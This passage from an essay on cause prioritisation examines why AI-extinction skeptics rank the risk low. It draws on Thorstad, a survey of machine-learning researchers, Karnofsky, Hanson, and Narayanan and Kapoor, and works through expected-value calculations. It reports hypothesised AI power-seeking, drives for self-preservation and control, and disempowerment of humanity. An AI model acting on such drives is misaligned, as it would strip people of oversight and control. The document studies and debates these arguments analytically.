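The philosopher David Thorstad is more cautious about both probability and priority. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and will permanently disempower humanity as a result. (This outcome is broader than extinction, since people could survive it.) He objects that an agent may find something useful without pursuing it by every available means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not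 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe therefore requires showing that AI systems will care so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to gain power. Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal argument nor a leading mathematical theorem shows this.

Thorstad accepts that training errors happen, but thinks the known examples fall far short of what a catastrophe would require. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said that it would not give everyone tumors to speed up research. This answer is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would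 do, though it does count against the idea that such systems must take instructions literally.

Many people who put the long-term future first regard AI as the main existential risk of this century. Thorstad writes at the end of his paper that doubts about how likely such threats are "may make it relatively more attractive to address other causes", such as poverty, global health and climate change. He reasons from a lower probability to a lower rank, the reverse of the critics' inference. But an argument can fail even when its conclusion is true, and his paper gives reasons to lower one's credence without establishing by how much.

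Other skeptics object to the probability estimates themselves, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do.

### What divides AI researchers

Experts' estimates of P(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from effectively zero to 99 percent. Field (2025) investigated why in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics and only about ten were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from interviews with AI experts.

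Field classed two of the statements as objections about priority. Forty-two percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Here too, the label "priority" covers beliefs about likelihood, because the statements are about when AGI will arrive and how large the danger is.

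But 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20 percent agreed both that the risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. So a researcher who calls the risks overstated may mean only that they are smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn them off, and that the risks were overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that researchers should be concerned. If these clusters reflect the main disagreement, it is about what AI systems are like, and debating how to weigh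 one cause against another would not resolve it.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. He asked how well people knew instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Among all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

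Even that correlation may exist because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, rather than because reading about it changes their minds. Field also gave each participant one of four texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their views. The texts were brief and only 87 people got past this stage, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. The response rate was about 10 percent, so people already interested in safety may also be overrepresented in the sample.

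### Inaction without a belief

The experts above have reasons for their low estimates. Some people who worry about AI think that having such reasons is unusual among machine-learning researchers, most of whom do little about extinction risk without ever having concluded that it is small. Field reports that in the largest survey of AI researchers, roughly 40 percent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent, so researchers as a group don't seem confident that AI will go well.

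On this account, a typical researcher hasn't thought much about extinction, or sees reasons both to worry and not to, and carries on as usual until the evidence becomes overwhelming. She assumes that future systems will be much like the ones she works with. Neither she nor her colleagues want to be the first to sound alarmed, so they all take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. If asked for a probability in a survey, she may write 10 percent, but that may not reflect a settled belief, because she tends to set aside outcomes that only abstract arguments support. A critic could then learn nothing from her ranking about how likely she thinks extinction is, because she has never formed a view.

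The account comes mostly from people frustrated by their colleagues' inaction, and it cannot be true of every researcher. One of Field's respondents, for example, wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI, which is a confident belief. Researchers who do fit the account are right to carry on as usual only if a clear warning will come early enough to act on, and many of them may never have considered how likely that is.

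## Can a risk rank low because little can be done about it?

Some skeptics who have looked closely at the risk of AI extinction rank it low because they think people can do little about it, though this reason was not among the themes in Rethink Priorities' study. GiveWell (2010), which recommends charities to donors, published an early example in a blog post about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on making future AI systems safe. The author saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. It would therefore be wrong to infer from this verdict that the author thought AI harmless.

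People who say that little can be done may mean different things. In the flood example, the councillor objected that the wall would not hold. She might also think that engineers should survey the river first, that the council could never enforce a ban on building beside it, or that the wall would trap floodwater inside the town. The equivalents for AI are that nobody knows a method that works, that it is too early to do the work, that nobody could enforce the available measures, and that those measures would increase the danger. A person can hold any of these views and still think extinction likely, but she would have to defend a different claim for each.

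### What the skeptic must believe about effort

If a skeptic ranks causes by marginal value, we can solve the earlier inequality for tractability instead of probability:

e < m′ / (p × s)

Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent but ranks it below the illustrative rival, which averts 100 deaths per $1 million. With 8 billion lives at stake, e, the share of the risk that $1 million removes, must be below 100 / (0.1 × 8 billion), or 1.25 in 10 million. If every further million removes the same share, $1 billion would remove less than 0.0125 percent of the risk, and the chance of extinction would still be above 9.99875 percent.

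| Her credence in extinction | Most that $1 million can remove | Most that $1 billion can remove | Most that $100 billion can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 in a million | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1.25 in 10 million | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2.5 in 100 million | 0.0025% | 0.25% |

She is therefore still committed to a claim about how likely effort is to change the outcome. The more likely she thinks extinction is, the smaller that chance must be for her ranking to hold, and it must be smaller still if she counts future people. If a trillion lives are at stake and she puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent, $1 million must remove less than one billionth of the risk.

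For the middle row to hold, the skeptic has to believe that $1 billion, enough to pay a thousand researchers $250,000 a year for four years, would leave more than 99.98 percent of the risk in place. This belief may be less extreme than it sounds, because e describes the next million dollars rather than the average million. If earlier donors have already paid for the most promising projects, the next million may achieve very little even though the field as a whole has achieved a lot.

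### Nobody knows a method that works

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Its staff hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI system "Friendly" goals, which would lead it to benefit people, before anyone built such a system. Karnofsky imagined that they had done this as well as anyone could, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked their formal argument that the system's goals were Friendly. He still thought that switching the system on would have a more than 90 percent chance of leading to disaster.

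The designers might have chosen goals with unforeseen consequences, or the system might have a flawed picture of the world that became apparent only after it had made large changes. These examples reflected his more general belief that complex plans usually fail when people can't test and adjust them. He also thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant for the AI that people eventually built.

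These odds are not enough to explain a low ranking by someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent. Suppose they apply separately, so that the theory has up to a 10 percent chance of being relevant and, if relevant, would remove up to 10 percent of the risk. The expected reduction is then up to 1 percent of the risk. If developing the theory cost $1 billion, each million dollars would remove up to 1 part in 100,000 of the risk, which is 80 times the limit in the table. To get below the limit, a donor would also have to think the institute had less than about a 1 in 80 chance of completing the theory.

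Karnofsky doubted that the institute was capable of achieving its mission. He found few impressive achievements or endorsements, and no clear goals against which outsiders could measure its progress. He also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because the mission was so important. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which someone extracts money by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward.

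The critics' inference is partly right about him, since he also called the institute's scenario highly unlikely. He suggested that specialized AI tools might transform the world before anyone built a system that was superhuman at everything, and make earlier theories about Friendly goals useless. But he described the wider aim of reducing the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that might cause extinction, as a "relatively high-potential cause" for philanthropy.

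Karnofsky later ranked work on AI risk much higher. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls that he once assumed AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, but came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise. He had also read more history and found many cases in which philanthropists achieved a great deal through reasoning alone, so he no longer insisted so strongly on projects that produce regular feedback. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, planned to make AI risk a major priority, and he credited the cause with "reasonable tractability" as well as extremely high importance. He had come to think both that the problem was bigger and that it was easier to solve, so we can't infer from his new ranking how much either estimate had changed.

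### The work would be worth more later

GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Karnofsky discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters. Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI system if it behaved unexpectedly. But he admitted that it was hard to say how valuable such tools were, because nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

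The economist Robin Hanson has made a fuller case for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he agreed that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, because it will be a large part of the world when it arrives. But he argued that people will understand the problem better later, and will have more to spend on it if they save their resources. He asked his interviewers to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He said it would have been crazy for them to found a field of research on either, because people should build up a field only shortly before they need it.

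Hanson accepted that people would have to prepare in advance in one case, if AI could go from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight, on a date nobody could predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued for such a scenario. Hanson thought it possible but overrated, because most innovation consists of many small steps. He mentioned a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the largest improvements were a small part of the total gain.

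The pattern of progress affects how urgent the work is. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, it has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving next year, which Hanson granted might be high enough to justify acting. If it depends on thousands of small advances, most of which nobody has made yet, the chance is far lower.

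In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people have usually needed detailed knowledge of how a system works in order to control it. He also pointed out that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later.

Suppose someone postpones spending $1 million on reducing AI risk and invests it for ten years at 5 percent above inflation. She will then have about $1.63 million in today's money, but it will come too late to reduce the risk that falls within those ten years. If each dollar removes the same share of the remaining risk then as it would now, waiting is better as long as less than 39 percent of the total risk falls in that period. If better knowledge also doubled what each dollar could achieve, the limit would rise to 69 percent. So a person who is certain that AI will kill everyone eventually can consistently leave the work for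 later, but on the first set of figures she must think there is less than a 39 percent chance that it happens within ten years.

Hanson easily met this condition in 2019, because he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate is harder to defend now. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a forecast by users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecast means little, because the question defines parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

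Researchers also have more of the concrete detail that Hanson thought they needed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI by August 2024, so researchers have many chances to observe how AI systems fail. Hanson could reply that these systems may have little in common with the ones that would be dangerous.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that the best time to act depends on the kind of work. People can see a danger more clearly as it approaches, which is a reason to leave some work for later. But choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and bringing more people into the field are worth more when done early, because later work builds on them. Ord recommended concentrating on these over the next decade, which has now passed. His disagreement with Hanson over building a field is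 largely about how much time is left. If the danger is ten years away, a field that takes twenty years to grow should already have been started, but starting it now would be premature if the danger is two centuries away.

### Nobody could enforce the rules

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in detail in their essay that governments could not enforce one popular response to AI risk, which is to limit the number of people and organizations that can obtain powerful AI. They call this response nonproliferation. A government might restrict exports of advanced chips, require a license to build powerful systems, or ban companies from releasing models that anyone can download and run.

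Such rules would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the cost of training even the best models is insignificant for a government or a rich company, so the rules would work only with unprecedented international coordination. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering that cost. Inspectors might be able to watch a few giant data centers, but this becomes less practical as smaller ones become sufficient to train capable models.

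If they are right, a skeptic could think extinction likely and still see no point in these restrictions. But an imperfect rule can still be worth having. If enforcing it cost $1 billion, it would match the illustrative rival by removing 0.0125 percent of a 10 percent risk. Delaying a dangerous system by a few months might achieve that if researchers used the time well. Falling costs also make it easier to copy last year's systems, but not necessarily to build the most powerful ones, so a rule aimed only at the most powerful systems might last longer.

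Besides costing money to enforce, restrictions reduce competition, delay the benefits of AI and limit people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor give particular weight to freedom. They think a liberal state should not restrict it on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who shares this view might oppose a licensing law even if it removed far more than 0.0125 percent of the risk.

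The difficulty of enforcement is only one reason they rank extinction low. They also expect people to remain in control of AI, and they call catastrophe from misaligned systems (those whose goals conflict with what people want) a "speculative" risk. They argue that if AI is a normal technology like electricity or the internet, inequality, job losses and mass surveillance are far more important. A better method of enforcement would probably not change that ranking.

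### Are such low figures credible?

Published estimates of how much extinction risk $1 million removes are matters of judgment, because no one can observe an extinction that would otherwise have happened. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues, with examples involving existential risk, that society can influence the far future enough to do more good that way than by buying bednets against malaria, which it treats as roughly the best use of money for people in the near future. But the argument counts a vast number of future beings, so it could hold even if e were far below the limits in the table, which count only people alive today.

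Effective altruists have also debated online how much it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from all causes. One assumed for the sake of argument that $100 billion would lower the probability by 0.1 percentage points. Another thought that less than $10 billion would be enough for the same reduction. A third expected the next $10 billion to lower it by perhaps a full percentage point, with much smaller gains from later spending.

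If the same prices held for a 10 percent risk from AI, $1 billion would remove 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percent of it, so each $1 million would avert 80, 800 or 8,000 deaths. At the lowest figure, work on extinction ranks just below the illustrative rival. A skeptic can therefore accept a 10 percent risk and still rank it low without being much more pessimistic about what effort can achieve than some people who take the risk seriously. By the debaters' figure, a real program that gives children preventive malaria medicine does better than the rival, saving a life for about $4,500, or some 220 lives per $1 million. Against that program, the limit on e at a credence of 10 percent rises from 1.25 to about 2.8 in 10 million.

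These figures show that a credence of 10 percent doesn't determine the ranking by itself. But they are informal guesses, and the highest is 100 times the lowest, so they can't prove the skeptic wrong.

Past work on the safety of existing AI systems supports both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for predicting a case that no doctor has spotted. Karnofsky feared this kind of failure, in which experts check a system carefully but discover their mistake only when people start to use it.

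But people did find the mistake, and they can correct mistakes of this kind. Developers of self-driving cars have improved them this way for more than two decades, testing them in gradually more realistic conditions and learning from the results. Safety work can therefore succeed when the early failures are small enough to survive. If dangerous AI systems are likely to fail in minor ways first, $1 million could easily remove more of the risk than the limits in the table allow. A skeptic has much better grounds for a very low e if people would not survive the first serious failure.

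A skeptic who expects safety work to fail may still have to fund it, because the expected benefit depends on the average of the possible values of e, which can be far higher than the most likely value. Suppose her best guess is that $1 million removes 1 part in 100 million of a 10 percent risk, which is well below the limit, but she also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it removes 1 part in 100,000. The average is then about 1 part in a million, which is eight times the limit. To rank extinction below the rival, she must put the chance of the higher figure at no more than about 1.2 percent.

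She has two good answers. If she is also unsure whether the work helps or harms, the average must include the bad possibilities. A 10 percent chance that $1 million adds 1 part in 100,000 to the risk would cancel the good possibility. She may also think people exaggerate the good possibilities because, as Karnofsky warned, they compare a new venture with the successful organizations they have heard of and forget the many that failed.

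Research can also raise e, which is a particular problem for anyone who ranks extinction low because no known method works. Suppose a $10 million research program had a 5 percent chance of finding a method with which the next $1 billion would remove 1 percent of a 10 percent risk. If it succeeded, that $1 billion would save 8 million lives in expectation, compared with 100,000 if donors spent it on the rival. Since donors could still fund the rival if the research failed, the program would save about 395,000 additional lives in expectation, while its $10 million would save only 1,000 if spent on the rival. So the skeptic must also believe that further research has almost no chance of finding such a method, or that nobody could tell whether it had. The second belief is close to Karnofsky's complaint about missing feedback.

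### Measures that make things worse

If a measure would increase the risk, e is negative and the measure ranks below anything that does some good, however likely extinction is. Suppose spending $1 million on it would raise the risk by one millionth of its current level. The expected loss is 80 lives if the probability of extinction is 1 percent and 4,000 if it is 50 percent. A person who thinks extinction is likely therefore has more reason to refuse to fund the measure than someone who thinks it unlikely, so we can't infer from a refusal that a person thinks the probability is low.

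The commenter who objected to Nanda's argument pointed out that many people in the field hold this view of careless safety research. Karnofsky similarly suggested that the Singularity Institute's work might add to the danger. He distinguished between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps finds the highest-scoring route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought that tools were safer and that developers could build most software as tools. He argued that the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by concentrating on how to build Friendly agents.

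Readers replied that the distinction between tools and agents might not last. One, a system administrator, said that whenever a program gave reliable answers, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Another worried that people might follow a tool's complicated plan without understanding what the plan would do. Developers have since tried to build agents for tasks such as booking travel, though Narayanan and Kapoor report that the agents' unreliability has been a major barrier. If people were always going to turn tools into agents, the institute's work on agents increased the danger less than Karnofsky feared, and might have been useful preparation.

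Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that nonproliferation measures, with limited exceptions, make AI risks worse in the long run. If many applications rely on the same few models, a single flaw could affect all of them, as happened in the 2000s when computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Defenses that depend on keeping a model secret fail if someone leaks it. Restricting the technology to a few companies also means that only their researchers have the access they need for safety work. Some developers might give an AI system more of a user's private data to help it judge which requests are malicious, and that access would make the system more powerful.

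This conclusion partly depends on what kind of AI people will build. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligent system and that the wider access they favor could make such a system harder to control. Someone who thought uncontrollable superintelligence was likely could accept everything they say about ordinary AI and still want the restrictions. Their claim that restrictions make things worse on balance therefore includes a judgment about how likely such a system is, though they have not tried to quantify it.

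Someone can also reject a harmful measure without ranking the problem low. A problem's rank depends on the best available use of the money, and if spending $1 million to promote a bad policy would increase the risk, spending $1 million to oppose it might reduce the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open what form they should take. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation but still want more funding for research on AI risks, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be like.

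To rank the problem itself low on these grounds, a skeptic would have to believe that every affordable measure, including further research and saving the money for later, is harmful or nearly useless. Karnofsky did not believe this in 2012. He advised donors determined to reduce existential risk to put their money into a fund until they found a better organization to support. He thought that withholding the money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it to the institute.

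## Does a higher probability always raise a risk's priority?

In the formula for marginal value, m = p × s × e, a higher probability (p) makes the work more valuable as long as the work does any good. But this holds only if s, the badness of extinction, stays the same when p changes. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that s often falls as p rises. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger in every century must also expect it to have a short future, so she should think less would be lost if it went extinct now.

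Thorstad argues that the view that existential risk is very high undermines the view that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. People often hold both views. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is an example of the first.

### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r, from all causes together. (His subject is existential risk, but the model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.) Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

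v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent per century this is worth 4 centuries, and at 1 percent it is worth 99.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r) / r, which together come to v / r. The gain is

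f × r × v / r = f × v

The risk cancels out. Let v be 1 and f be 10 percent. If r is 20 percent, this century's risk falls to 18 percent and the expected value rises from 4 to 4.1. If r is 1 percent, this century's risk falls to 0.9 percent and the expected value rises from 99 to 99.1. The gain is 0.1 in both cases. The same proportional cut adds 20 times as much to the chance of survival when the risk is higher, but survival is then worth 5 centuries instead of 100.

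Halving a risk of 20 percent may be harder than halving a risk of 2 percent, so one might prefer to compare cuts of a fixed size. Thorstad replies that this comparison is even worse for the pessimist. Cutting this century's risk by a fixed amount d gains d × v / r, which falls as the risk r rises. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5 centuries when it is 2 percent.

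The right comparison depends on the work. A better method of testing AI systems might prevent a tenth of all fatal failures, however many there would have been, which is a relative reduction. Blocking one route to extinction that had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone is roughly an absolute reduction. A pessimist may also believe that big risks are easier to reduce because nobody has tried the obvious measures. In that case f rises with r, and so does the value of the work.

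If f stays fixed, a critic can infer something about f from a low ranking, but nothing about r. Suppose a century is worth 10 billion lives and the rival cause again averts 100 deaths per $1 million. Extinction then ranks below the rival only if $1 million removes less than 1 part in 100 million of the risk. That threshold is the same whether the credence is 1 percent or 50 percent, so a high credence no longer counts against a low ranking, but the skeptic must still be very doubtful that spending can reduce the risk.

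### Better centuries and lasting cuts

It is unrealistic to assume that all centuries are equally valuable, because later ones may have more people living better lives. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a relative cut gains f × v / r. Work on extinction then becomes more valuable, but the increase is largest for people who think the risk is low. A 10 percent cut is worth half a present century at a risk of 20 percent and 50 centuries at 0.2 percent. If growth is faster, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries at the higher risk and 49,950 at the lower.

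People might also lower the risk in every century from now on. If the risk started at 20 percent per century, a permanent 10 percent cut would gain them only five ninths of a century, and even a 90 percent cut would gain only 45 centuries. Both gains would again be larger if the starting risk were lower.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar paradox by a different argument in *The Paradox of Doom*, which examines how the risk of extinction affects people's patience. Parents who die early can still benefit the future through their children, but not if everyone dies, so the risk of extinction makes every distant benefit worth less. At a risk of 1 percent a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 61 percent of its value, and at 5 percent it keeps about 8 percent. The economists conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater have less incentive to invest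 in preventing it. They allow an exception when people believe a measure would lower the risk, because its success would also make the future worth more. This exception covers much of what is in dispute, since people fund safety work in the hope that it will lower the risk.

### A time of perils

The simple model assumes that the danger never ends, but many pessimists think it will end. According to the time of perils hypothesis, a name Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high now because people have acquired destructive technologies before learning to manage them, and it will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

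Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century and the next, and 0.1 percent in every century after that. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 percent, raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. The safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the cut is worth 1.6 percent of that, or about 16. The same cut was worth 0.1 in the simple model, so the hypothesis makes it 160 times as valuable.

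Probability also matters again, but a higher probability doesn't always raise a risk's priority. The table uses Thorstad's formula to calculate the value, in centuries, of a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, with the later risk still at 0.1 percent.

| Risk per century while the danger lasts | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
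| 10% | 10 | 9 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts for one century, the value of the work rises in proportion to the risk, as the critics assume. If it lasts for ten centuries, the value rises at first and then falls, because at a risk of 50 percent per century humanity has almost no chance of reaching safety whatever people do now. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The person facing the dangerous weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but the person facing the dangerous year will almost certainly die and would do better to enjoy the time left.

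### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. Pessimists think new technology makes the risk high, and future technology will be more powerful, so by their own reasoning the risk seems likely to grow.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a drop in risk. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Another is that all countries might act as one. He argues that the gain would be much smaller than the hypothesis requires, because China and India each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people. A government that cared about everyone would therefore have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does.

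The reason Thorstad takes most seriously comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer, because further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the pessimists mainly fear technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since people who learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Governments may also spend far less on safety than would be optimal in the model.

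Others hope that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take control of the Earth.

A further argument is that advanced AI could end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this to a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper, and *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) likewise limits its claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Commenters on Harris's summary of the paper disagreed about whether this was reasonable. One thought AI was the main reason most people believe in a time of perils, so leaving it out meant attacking a straw man. Another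 replied that a paper should be about one thing and that nobody had shown a benevolent AI would fix everything. The omission matters a good deal here because the disputed rankings are of extinction from AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, goes further and argues that the simple model doesn't fit AI risk. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may go through the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, and if people survive it, the danger may not return. Someone could then put the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent this century and expect a much lower chance in the next. That person would be in the table's first column if other risks were also low, and their high estimate would make work on AI risk more valuable.

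The critique also argues that nobody needs to be confident of lasting safety. It puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the reply was that the estimate was subjective. But even a small chance raises the average a lot. If someone gives the two-century peril above a 10 percent chance and permanent danger 90 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries. That is 17 times the simple model's figure.

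A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to assuming a constant risk on statistical grounds. If humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the reason is probably that the risk was lower than people had thought, rather than that humanity was lucky 79 times, so the risk will probably be low in the 80th century too. Suppose we think it equally likely that the risk is 20 percent in every century and that it is 1 percent in every century. The average risk is 10.5 percent now, but about 3 percent among the futures in which humanity survives ten centuries. The expected value of the future is 51.5 centuries, compared with 8.5 under a constant risk of 10.5 percent.

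This objection doesn't support the pessimist's case by itself. In each of the two possible worlds, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk still gains 0.1 centuries, so the average gain is also 0.1. Another commenter in the same discussion warned that it is easy to mistakenly combine the high risk of one kind of world with the long future of another. The work becomes far more valuable only if the same world is dangerous this century and safe afterwards.

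One reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), answers a different paper by Thorstad. It argues that even if humanity never becomes safe, advanced technology might create immense value in a short time before extinction. If every century after this one were worth 1,000 times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent would gain the value of about 80 present centuries at a constant risk of 20 percent per century, and about 99 at 1 percent. Extinction could then rank very high, though still slightly higher for the optimist than for the pessimist.

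### Counting only people now alive

The simple model's result depends on counting future generations. The gain from a relative cut, f × v, has two parts. As the risk rises, the gain from saving the present century, f × r × v, grows, while the gain from saving later centuries, f × (1 − r) × v, shrinks by the same amount. With a 10 percent cut, the present century contributes 0.02v and later centuries 0.08v at a risk of 20 percent, compared with 0.001v and 0.099v at a risk of 1 percent.

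A person who counts only people now alive can ignore the second part, because nearly all of them will be dead by the next century. If $1 million removes one millionth of the risk, it averts 80 of their deaths in expectation if the person puts the risk at 1 percent, and 1,600 at 20 percent. The work's value is again proportional to the probability, and at 20 percent it is well above the illustrative rival's 100 deaths averted.

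Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that his arguments do little to weaken that justification. They therefore do little to weaken Nanda's case for working on AI, which doesn't depend on a theory about future generations. They also don't help a skeptic who says that only present people matter, so she has to explain her low ranking of AI risk in some other way.

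### What the skeptic must believe about later centuries

Thorstad's argument shows that a person could consistently assign a risk a high probability and still rank it low for this reason, but it is hard to find anyone who does. In the discussion of his 2022 post, Thorstad wrote that he did not consider himself a pessimist about existential risk. He says his more recent case for other causes rests on doubts about how likely the threats are.

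A skeptic who did give this explanation would no longer have to think extinction unlikely this century, but she would have to think the danger will probably continue for many centuries. If she thinks humanity faces the danger from AI only once, she must expect other dangers to replace it.

How confident she has to be depends on her other figures. Suppose she puts the risk at 20 percent per century, values a century at 10 billion lives, and thinks $1 million removes one billionth of this century's risk. If the risk never falls, the money saves the equivalent of 10 lives, compared with the rival's 100. If the risk drops to 0.1 percent per century after two centuries, the money saves about 1,600. To keep extinction below the rival, she must put the chance of that drop at less than about 5.7 percent, which is near the bottom of the range that Thorstad's critic proposed for lasting safety. To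 change her ranking, a critic would have to challenge her view of later centuries, since evidence that AI is dangerous now would not be enough.

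## Can a low ranking mean only that someone else should do the work?

The calculations so far have treated a low ranking as a view about where society's next million dollars should go. But a skeptic may instead be stating a personal priority, like the councillor who left flood defenses to another authority. Someone can think AI will probably kill everyone, want governments to spend billions on preventing it, and still devote her own career to reducing bias in hiring software.

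But this explanation covers only what she says about her own share of the work, and some of the best-known AI ethics researchers have said a lot about what everyone else should do.

### Why one person's list can differ from society's

Skill is an obvious reason to leave work to someone else. Suppose an expert on hiring software can complete either ten useful audits a year or two useful studies of how to control advanced AI, while a mathematician can complete either three audits or six studies. Both agree that a study does three times as much good as an audit. If an audit counts as 1, the expert achieves 10 by auditing and 6 by studying control, while the mathematician achieves 3 and 18. The expert has a comparative advantage in auditing, so she should keep doing it even though she thinks a study does more good than an audit. According to *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, many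 of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences between the people who do it.

Her choice still loosely limits what she can believe. If she thought a study did more than five times as much good as an audit, she should switch, unless learning the new field would take too long.

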